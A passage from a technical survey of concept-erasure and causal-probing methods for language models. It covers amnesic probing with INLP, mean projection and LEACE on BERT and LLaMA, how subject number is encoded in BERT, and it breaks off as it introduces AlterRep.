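As Barez and colleagues point out, the clean erasure that amnesic probing assumes is especially hard to achieve for part of speech at the last layer, because the activation there determines which word BERT outputs. The direction that separates determiners from nouns also helps to separate "the" from "house", so erasing it removes part of the word's identity. The result shows that BERT's output depends on directions that distinguish parts of speech, but not whether BERT uses an abstract category of "determiner" to predict a word. Elazar and colleagues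 similarly caution that what they erased is an approximation of the abstract property.

### Phrase boundaries: decodable and apparently unused

A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy and phrase ends with 83%, where always guessing the more common label would score about 59%. Erasing this information raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while removing random directions lowered it slightly. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network and suggest that it may have processed them earlier.

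However, a null result from INLP is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew what result to expect. Their models judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single noun phrase. By construction, the right answer depends on only two features: how the noun phrases are related (for instance, one may be more general than the other) and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation.

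In one of the better models, a version of BERT's successor RoBERTa, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both changed it by 0.3. Erasing the answer itself cut a probe's accuracy at reading it from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. The model's final classifier received only the edited activation, so the activation must still have contained the answer in some form that INLP had missed. A second RoBERTa model lost 16.5 points in the same test, so the method doesn't always fail this way.

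Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels. When a property has two or three labels, each round of projection removes only a few directions, and a large activation probably holds enough redundant information to make up for them. Phrase boundaries have two labels each. They also found that the effect of random edits varied considerably between draws, so relying on a single random baseline is risky.

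Even the last layer may not be safe from this problem. In a February 2021 talk on *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar noted that BERT only multiplies the last activation by a matrix to score the words, which suggested that this layer couldn't use a property that no linear classifier can read. Two of the four researchers on that paper later found a flaw in this reasoning. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that the choice among several outputs can reveal a property that no linear classifier can read.

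Their example has four clusters of activations, one in each quadrant of a plane. The property is present in the top-right and bottom-left clusters and absent in the other two, the same arrangement that prevents a linear probe from distinguishing black and white discs in Othello-GPT. But a linear layer with four possible output words can assign a different word to each quadrant, so the word reveals whether the property is present. BERT chooses among tens of thousands of words, so it could in principle use information about phrase boundaries that remained after the erasure. The null result supports only the narrower claim that the directions INLP found for phrase boundaries do not help BERT predict a word that is already in its input.

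### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues also compared probe accuracy with the effect of erasure across all six properties and found no correlation. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, had a magnitude of about 0.09 (p = 0.87). They conclude that probing results give no information about behaviour.

Six properties are too few to support that. With six points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The result also depends on how one measures probe performance and the effect of erasure. The named-entity probe scores 93.5%, for example, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. Ranking the properties by how far the probe beats this majority rate gives a correlation of 0.77 with the accuracy lost to erasure. Using raw probe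 accuracy, but subtracting the loss from the random control from the loss due to erasure, gives 0.58. Neither correlation is significant, but both are well above zero.

The effect of erasure is itself confounded by the number of directions removed. Sorting the six properties by accuracy lost gives the same order as sorting them by directions removed, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. Properties with more labels have more directions removed per round, which does more damage. Elazar and colleagues therefore decline to rank the properties by importance, and the same confound undermines the correlation. Individual cases like phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be decodable without being used, subject to the reservations above.

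### When BERT has to guess the word

Predicting a visible word is an odd test of a language model because the activation can carry the word's identity directly to the output. BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden words, and Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word replaced by a mask. Before any edit, accuracy was 56.98% for the first three properties and 57.71% for the rest.

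| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Property erased | Random directions removed | Label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19% | 820 | 4.67% | 4.67% | 20.46% |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32% | 675 | 6.01% | 24.69% | 59.51% |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40% | 240 | 33.28% | 54.55% | 66.49% |
| Named entity | 90.68% | 95 | 48.39% | 56.88% | 60.35% |
| Phrase start | 85.53% | 35 | 56.89% | 57.46% | 60.97% |
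| Phrase end | 83.21% | 52 | 56.19% | 57.27% | 60.80% |

The dependency result is now uninformative. INLP's count of removed directions reached 820 in a 768-dimensional space, and both edits left exactly the same accuracy because both erased the whole activation. Coarse part of speech again differs from its control by 21 points.

Here, erasing phrase ends lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, and erasing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8, compared with 0.3. The effects are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if BERT makes some use of phrase structure when predicting a word from context. The first experiment may have shown no loss partly because its task was easy.

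The overall drop for coarse part of speech hides large differences between kinds of word:

| Kind of word | Before | Part of speech erased | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01% | 4.28% | 72.94% |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 16.64% | 83.53% |
| Particle | 96.40% | 18.74% | 95.71% |
| Pronoun | 70.29% | 33.23% | 61.93% |
| Verb | 46.72% | 34.99% | 44.85% |
| Noun | 42.91% | 34.26% | 38.94% |

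Accuracy fell most for words from small, closed classes. Identifying a missing word as a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, while identifying it as a noun leaves thousands. Accuracy on nouns fell by less than 9 points, and random removal alone accounts for nearly half of that drop.

The kinds of errors BERT made after the erasure are more informative than their number. It replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". Elazar and colleagues ran an automatic tagger over the model's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. As with the edited Othello boards, general damage to the model would not obviously produce such a specific change.

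A narrower erasure supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed only the distinction between one part-of-speech tag and all others, using 60 rounds for each tag. Erasing "determiner or not" lowered overall accuracy from 56.98% to 51.04%, and erasing "punctuation or not" lowered it to 53.12%. Erasing "noun or not" lowered it to 55.79%, barely below the 56.05% to 56.49% that remained after random removal.

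### Erasing at earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also edited earlier layers. They fitted a projection to one layer's activations, applied it there, and let the remaining layers run. This tests something different from the last-layer experiment, because the remaining layers are nonlinear and can rebuild what the edit removed.

Later layers often recovered part of speech after it was erased. With the input words unmasked, the researchers erased coarse part of speech at each of the first seven layers in turn, and new probes at later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After an erasure in the second half of the network, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal. If a layer still encodes the word "the", the model can presumably recompute that it is a determiner. The edit also skipped the special markers that open and close BERT's input, so attention could still draw unedited information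 from them. If word prediction survives an early erasure, BERT may therefore have recovered part of speech and used it.

Part of speech was much harder to recover when words were masked. After it was erased at the second layer, probes on later layers had accuracies between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the majority rate of 31.8%. BERT has no copy of a masked word, so it has to infer the part of speech from the neighbouring words.

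The effect of erasure on word prediction also varied by layer, and it was not largest at the layers where probes were most accurate. With words visible, a probe predicted coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but the gap between erasure and random removal peaked at layer 11, at 41 points. With words masked, the effect was strongest around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes were accurate only towards the end of the network.

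The result for visible words conflicts with an influential account by Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), who used probes to argue that BERT handles part of speech in its early layers and more complex properties later. They studied a larger version of BERT, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. It is also uncertain which layer is damaged most. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment in *LEACE* with visible words and a slightly different set of tags, and found that INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Their erasure removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and with an edit that large it is hard to tell whether a layer depends on part of speech or is just easily disrupted.

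## The same erasure with smaller edits

INLP often removed hundreds of dimensions from BERT's activations, which made the resulting damage hard to interpret. Later methods can hide a property from linear probes by removing fewer dimensions than the property has labels. Rerunning the BERT experiments with these methods produced smaller effects and much cleaner controls.

### Why a probe reads more than its target

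A probe for one property can also pick up features of another. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest training points. Only those points determine the plane's direction. If another feature agrees with the label on them, the classifier gives it weight because doing so increases the margin. Logistic regression approaches the same plane if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

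For example, suppose an activation $(m, p)$ takes four equally common values: $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ in class A, and $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$ in class B. The sign of $p$ always gives the class. The sign of $m$ matches the class only half the time, no better than guessing, but it matches on the two points nearest the line $p = 0$. A classifier that uses only $p$ has a margin of 1. One that uses $m + p$ is also always right, and its margin is $\sqrt{2}$, the largest possible for these points.

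If the model uses only $m$, projecting out the classifier's direction changes its input to $(m - p)/2$, which is zero for two of the four points and double the original value for the other two. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a second round of INLP reduces every activation to $(0, 0)$, which destroys the model's performance even though the model never used the property. Kumar and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in higher dimensions. The first projection can mix the property's features with others, later projections cannot undo the damage, and enough rounds can erase the whole activation.

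Kumar and colleagues also tested this on classifiers that should not have relied on the property. One classifier, built on RoBERTa, predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. The property was the presence of a negation word such as "no" or "never", which tends to go with contradiction in the MultiNLI data. They trained the classifier on examples that either all contained a negation word or all lacked one, so erasing negation should not have affected it. They then ran INLP on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees. Whenever there was any correlation, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

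Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was meant to erase sentence length. When the two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the property. They describe the method as relying only on the drop in accuracy and omit its two controls, but those controls probably would not have prevented the error. Random directions rarely line up with the feature that INLP damages, so removing them would look harmless by comparison. Giving the negation label back would restore some accuracy, because negation helps predict contradiction, and this would look like further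 evidence of use.

### Equal means

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear erasure therefore has to make the class means equal. In the four-point example, the class means after one round of INLP are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so a new linear classifier can still tell the classes apart.

One half of the proof takes two steps. Let $L$ be a loss that is convex in the classifier's scores, such as cross-entropy. For any linear classifier $Wh + b$ and label $z$,

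$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Wh + b,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid z] + b,\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(W\,\mathbb{E}[h] + b,\, z)\big].$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The first step applies this within each class. The second step holds because the class means are equal. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives the same scores to every input, so no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess.

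For the converse, suppose a constant guess already minimises cross-entropy. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to $W$ must be zero at $W = 0$. For class $i$ that derivative is

$$-P(z = i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid z = i] - \mathbb{E}[h]\big),$$

which is zero only if the mean of class $i$ equals the overall mean.

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. If one class has points at −1, −1 and 2 on a line and the other has points at 1, 1 and −2, both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly. A probe trained to minimise cross-entropy would not find that threshold, because giving every point the same probability minimises its loss.

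### Mean projection and LEACE

The simplest way to make two class means equal is to project out the vector that joins them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, called *mean projection*, before Belrose and colleagues proved the theorem. A property with $k$ classes needs $k - 1$ directions. Unlike a maximum-margin classifier, the mean depends on every point, although a few outliers can distort it.

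When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiments on gender in GloVe word vectors, a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. INLP did better on some tests of word similarity and gender bias, but adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same gains. This suggests that INLP's later rounds mostly remove information at random.

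*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar inefficiency when the property is a number and the probe is a linear regression. Removing one direction, the covariance between the activations and the target, is then enough. INLP instead removes the regression's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction. When two classes are coded as numbers, the covariance points along the difference between the class means, so the best single projection is mean projection.

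LEACE makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. With $\mu$ for the mean activation and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the edit is

$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu).$$

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the mean and multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This step, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations between coordinates. The matrix $P$ then picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the labels. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the last step subtracts the result from the original activation. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

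Mean projection sets the component along the mean difference to zero. LEACE replaces it with the best linear guess from what remains, which preserves more of the original activation. The four points show the difference:

| Original $(m, p)$ | Class | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | A | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
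| $(-1, 3)$ | A | $(-2, 2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| $(-1, -1)$ | B | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| $(1, -3)$ | B | $(2, -2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Average squared change | | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Both newer methods erase the class and leave $m$ unchanged, so a model that uses only $m$ would behave exactly as before. One round of INLP is a smaller edit than either, but it doesn't erase the class.

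### Part of speech in BERT again

Belrose and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer experiment on BERT with both LEACE and INLP. Their data had 18 tags, so LEACE lowered the rank of the activations by only 17, while INLP lowered it by 360. After INLP's 20 rounds, a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than the majority rate.

The two methods give different results for where part of speech matters. LEACE barely affected BERT's word predictions before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Layer 11 is also where Elazar and colleagues had found the widest gap between erasure and random removal, so INLP's peak at layer 6 probably reflects the size of the edit.

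Later layers can recover part of speech after an early erasure, so Belrose and colleagues also erased it at every layer of a model, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. Because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, they fitted and applied LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, using the activations produced by the earlier edits. INLP would be useless for this, because its accumulated damage would reduce the output to gibberish.

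They scrubbed two families of models that predict the next token, Meta's LLaMA and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. An automatic tagger labeled the parts of speech. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older method that projects out the same directions as mean projection, without LEACE's adjustment for correlations. The last row is the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

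| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequency only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

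Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The effect is far larger than that of random removal. But SAL and LEACE erase the same linear information, so the extra loss under SAL, 1.51 bits in LLaMA 7B, must come from side effects. Some of the loss under LEACE may also come from side effects, because minimising the average change to the activations, as LEACE does, doesn't guarantee the least harm to the model.

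The edits probably had side effects in Pythia. After scrubbing, three of the four models predict text worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that, so the edits seem to have pushed these models into states where they actively mispredict.

Random directions are also a weak control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 17 random directions account for little of the variation between activations, while directions that separate nouns from verbs probably account for a good deal. Erasing an unrelated property with equally large differences between its class means would be a stricter test. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on much narrower properties than part of speech.

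### Repeating the BERT experiment

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran amnesic probing on three of the original six properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. INLP removed 779 directions for dependency labels, 765 for fine part of speech and 240 for coarse part of speech, while mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12, respectively. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words when they are visible, which was 94.12% before any edit.

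| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

Erasing dependency labels lowers performance by 7 points with LEACE and 15 with mean projection. These drops are informative because random removal now lowers performance by less than half a point. With INLP, BERT barely functioned after either label erasure or random removal.

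Mean projection and LEACE both make the class means equal on the data used to fit them, but LEACE changes the activations less. The additional 7 points lost under mean projection are therefore hard to attribute to the removal of dependency labels. The LEACE figures are better estimates of the effect of removing those labels, though even they may be too high.

Restoring the true labels raised accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% after either of the newer edits, close to full recovery, but to only 87.1% after INLP for dependency labels. The final scores are more meaningful than the gains, because this control used a different output layer, whose accuracy without the labels was below 6% in every case.

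The masked version of the experiment, which hides the target word, gave similar results. LEACE lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 48.20% when it erased dependency labels, to 37.60% for fine part of speech and to 50.44% for coarse part of speech. Random removal lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point each time.

### Which of the original claims survive

The results still support the claim that BERT's predictions depend on coarse part of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Accuracy fell by 32 points in the original experiment and by 4 with LEACE. The loss still mainly affects small, closed classes of words. Under both newer methods, accuracy on determiners dropped by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. Those percentages seem to be based on very few words, since the figures for determiners are all multiples of 1/34.

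For fine part of speech, the original INLP experiment found that erasure did far more harm than random removal, but in the new run random removal did more harm. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute this reversal to chance differences in how many rounds INLP needed. LEACE and mean projection still show a large effect, so the conclusion still holds, with better evidence than it originally had. The new experiment also provides the first usable evidence for dependency labels.

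With these smaller edits, fine part of speech seems to matter most, rather than dependency labels as with INLP. These results still don't rank the properties by importance, because the losses again follow the number of directions removed.

The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries to predict visible words has not been retested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for phrase boundaries or named entities, and argue that new methods would have added little anyway. That seems wrong for phrase boundaries. The original null result was weak because INLP can miss information about properties with two labels. LEACE fixes this problem for linear information, so a null result from LEACE would have been more convincing. All the published figures in the new experiment come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in the repeat runs they tried.

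### Correlated properties

In the four-point example, $m$ was uncorrelated with the class overall, so equalising the means left it alone. When two properties are correlated across the whole dataset, no linear erasure can separate them cleanly. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for a property $z$ and a second label $w$, each with two values. Suppose an edit makes $z$ linearly unreadable among inputs that share the same $w$, so that the mean activation depends only on $w$. Call the two means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. Then

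$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid z{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z{=}0] = \big(P(w{=}1 \mid z{=}1) - P(w{=}1 \mid z{=}0)\big)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

If $z$ and $w$ are correlated, the first factor is not zero, so the overall means can be equal only if $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, which erases $w$ too. An edit that erases $z$ across the whole dataset must therefore either destroy the linear information about $w$ or leave $z$ readable within groups that share the same $w$.

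He and colleagues found the second outcome in chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from the vectors of three image models, but classifiers could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose a variant that equalises the means within each diagnosis.

The same problem affects the BERT results. Dependency labels and parts of speech overlap heavily, since a word with the dependency label "determiner" is nearly always a determiner. The 7 points lost after erasing dependency labels may therefore partly reflect lost information about part of speech. Equalising the means of the dependency labels within each part of speech would better test whether BERT uses grammatical relations as such. LEACE therefore answers only part of Kumar and colleagues' objection. It avoids damaging features that a classifier picks up needlessly, but it still removes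 whatever is correlated with the property.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even when classes have equal means, a nonlinear classifier may be able to tell them apart. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used mean projection to remove gender from GloVe vectors, but a nonlinear classifier still predicted it with 81.6% accuracy, only slightly lower than after INLP. The layers after an edit are also nonlinear, so a model may still use a property that LEACE has erased.

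The linear guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit. On Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' test data, a new linear probe predicted dependency labels with 14.33% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 11.44% for always guessing the most common label.

Testing an erasure on the data used to fit it is also misleading. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, points out that mean projection gives the two classes the same centre. Leaving one point out moves its own class's centre away from it, so a classifier that assigns points to the nearest centre will get every left-out point wrong, except one that lies exactly on the centre. These errors can be mistaken for perfect erasure, but reversing the predictions would recover the labels. After INLP, Johansson could often recover the original grouping by putting dissimilar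 points together, even when the data had started as pure noise. Fitting the edit on separate data avoids this problem.

Nonlinear erasure is improving, but it can still require large edits. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found that a property became steadily harder to recover as their method removed more dimensions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the property, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code plus the property's value. On BERT vectors of short biographies, they reduced a classifier's accuracy on gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while another classifier still predicted profession with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for the previous best method.

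The guarantee of complete erasure holds only if reconstruction is perfect and the property is independent of everything else in the activation. The original model also can't use the erased code directly. The decoder has to convert it back to an ordinary activation, which requires a value for the property, so in an experiment on a running model the method replaces the property's value instead of removing it.

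### Complete and selective edits

Leftover traces of a property can make it look less important than it is, and an edit's side effects can make it look more important. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures the first problem with a *completeness* score and the second with a *selectivity* score. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Their harmonic mean, called *reliability*, is low if either score is low.

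Canby, Davies and colleagues measured the effects of the edits with validation probes, which they trained on unedited activations from sentences not used to design the edits. The probe for the edited property should give the new value a probability of 1 after an edit that flips the property, and should give every value the same probability after an erasure. If the edit is selective, a probe for the other property should make the same prediction as before.

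They tested this on BERT with sentences that required a choice between a singular and a plural verb. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the number of a different noun just before the verb. The table gives the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains its projection adversarially against a linear classifier. AlterRep flips a property by pushing activations across the decision boundaries of INLP's classifiers. The gradient method, FGSM, changes the activation so that a nonlinear probe predicts the other value.

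| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP erases information and AlterRep flips it, using the same classifiers, but flipping is far more complete and only slightly less selective. Gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in layers 10 to 12. The two erasure methods came last at nearly every layer.

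The low completeness of erasure has two possible explanations. INLP and R-LACE may leave nonlinear traces that the nonlinear validation probes can still read. Canby and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the probes may respond unpredictably to an activation without subject number. An activation with a plural subject resembles many in the probes' training data, but one without number does not, because no English sentence has a subject without number.

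A low completeness score may mean that the property is still there or that the probe has a fixed bias on unfamiliar input, and their formula can't distinguish the two. If a probe confidently answers "singular" for every erased activation, its output carries no information about the original subject, but the edit scores zero for completeness. BERT's later layers could have a similar bias and treat an erased subject as singular. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, and the equal-means theorem doesn't let us predict its score, because the theorem covers linear probes trained after the edit, not nonlinear probes trained before it.

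## Subject number in BERT, present in every word and used in a few

A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "the boy goes" and "the boys go". BERT can't reliably choose the right form without information about the subject, so researchers can assume that the model uses subject number somewhere and ask where.

Probes alone can't show which words' activations BERT uses for the subject's number, because the number can be decoded almost everywhere. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) showed this in *Spying on your neighbors* with five-word sentences such as "The lawyers betrayed the judge". The past-tense verb has the same form for one lawyer or several, so only the subject noun reveals the number. They trained a small nonlinear classifier on BERT's last-layer activations, one word position at a time. It recovered the subject's number from every word, even "the", although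 less well from the object noun. GloVe vectors, which don't depend on the rest of the sentence, gave chance accuracy everywhere except at the subject. BERT must therefore have added the information to the other words' activations from context.

### Editing one word at a time

Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, tested which of these copies BERT uses. Their 6,000 sentences follow a template, such as "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter", and each is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number. They trained a separate linear probe to predict subject number at each word position and layer. The probes were accurate for most words from the first layer onward, and for all of them in later layers.

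They then hid the verb behind a mask and edited one word's activation at one layer, in two ways. In a swap, they replaced the activation with the same word's activation from the partner sentence. In a flip, they reflected the activation $z$ across the plane of the probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$:

$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

The edit flips the sign of the probe's score and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. Its effect was measured as the total probability BERT gave to all present-tense verbs of the wrong number. Without an edit, this total was close to zero, while verbs of the right number received about 80%.

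Swapping the adjective, the object or the object's article had no effect at any layer. Swapping the subject had a strong effect in the early layers, and swapping the masked verb did in the later ones. Swapping "this" or "these" had a slightly weaker effect than swapping the subject, in the same layers. The adverb, which doesn't agree with anything, had a small effect of about 5 points in layers 9 and 10. Hanna and colleagues conclude that BERT uses number only in the subject and the words that agree with it.

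These null results are stronger than the ones from INLP. A swap replaces the whole activation, so no linear or nonlinear trace of the original number can remain in that word at that layer. But the swap leaves the activations of every other word unchanged, so if the adjective held a back-up copy that mattered only when the subject's number was missing, this experiment would make it look unused.

The flip gave similar results at the masked verb and the article, but it had almost no effect at the subject. Without the swap, this weak effect would have looked like evidence that BERT does not use number there. Hanna and colleagues suggest that BERT may store the subject's number in a form their probe did not find, or that the flip works badly on nouns that BERT splits into several tokens.

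The swaps gave similar results in larger and smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. The smaller ones were *distilled*, or trained to imitate a bigger model. In Ravichander and colleagues' letter experiment, smaller encoders held less irrelevant information, but probes on the distilled models still accurately read the subject's number from words where the models didn't use it.

### Probing scores cannot pick out the used words

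Causal experiments take more work than probing, so a probing score that identified the words where BERT uses subject number would be useful. Hanna and colleagues tried three scores, including accuracy and *V-information*. Accuracy failed because it was high for used and unused words alike. V-information, which measures how much the activation reduces a probe's cross-entropy compared with guessing from label frequencies, closely followed accuracy.

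The third score, *codelength*, measures how easily a probe learns the property. The researchers train a probe on a small part of the data, measure how many bits it needs to encode the labels of the next part, add that part to the training data, and repeat. The codelength is the total number of bits, which is low if the probe learns from few examples. The score seemed promising because a model might store the information it needs in a more accessible form.

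In the word vectors, before the first layer, codelength was lower for the subject, its article and the visible verb than for other words, but these are the words whose spelling shows the number. When the researchers masked the verb, its codelength was no longer unusually low, although BERT still relied on the number stored at that position. By the last layer, the difference in codelength between words that agree with the subject and words that don't had mostly disappeared, though codelength stayed high for the object.

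### Nouns and verbs use different directions

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) had already examined the two most important positions, the subject and the masked verb, in sentences from Wikipedia. They used INLP to erase number at either position, one layer at a time, and recorded how often BERT then preferred the wrong verb form. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, where layer 0 is the initial word vectors.

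| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 6 points at layer 0 and by no more than 1 point at later layers. Since the subject's number matters in early layers and the verb's in late layers, the information must move from the subject to the verb in between. A linear probe on the subject is still almost perfect at every layer, including the last four, where erasing number does not lower performance.

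At layer 8, neither edit does much harm. BERT still needs the number at that point, but several words probably encode it by then and can compensate for the loss of one. A probe can read number from the masked verb around layer 7, but erasing it there is harmless because later layers can retrieve it again.

Lasri and colleagues also asked whether BERT has one direction for number or several. Removing directions learned from nouns had no effect at the masked verb, and removing directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes point in roughly opposite directions. This may be partly because some words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs.

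A probe trained on nouns and verbs together perfectly classified the number of nouns, verbs and masked verbs. But erasing the information such probes used had little effect at the masked verb. The fact that one probe can treat number as a single property doesn't mean that BERT uses it that way.

Lasri and colleagues tested how number information reaches the masked verb by blocking attention across ranges of layers. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking every word's attention to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. However, the second edit also stops the subject from attending to itself, so some of the larger drop may come from damage to the subject's own activation. In the small agreement models that Sharma and colleagues trained, blocking only the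 direct link between subject and verb usually reduced accuracy to chance.

This seems to conflict with Hanna and colleagues' finding that the words in between barely matter, but they edited one word at a time. If number reaches the verb through several words at once, changing one of them may have no visible effect.

### Flipping a property with AlterRep

Erasing number can at most reduce BERT to guessing between two verb forms, and many other kinds of damage can do the same. Flipping a property allows a more specific prediction, because the model should then behave as if the property had the opposite value. Ravfogel, Prasad, Linzen and Goldberg introduced AlterRep to flip properties in this way in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

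AlterRep starts with the $m$ perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that INLP finds, each scaled to length 1. Let $h^N$ be the part of the activation that remains after projecting all of them out. INLP would stop there. AlterRep puts the removed components back, all with the same chosen sign:

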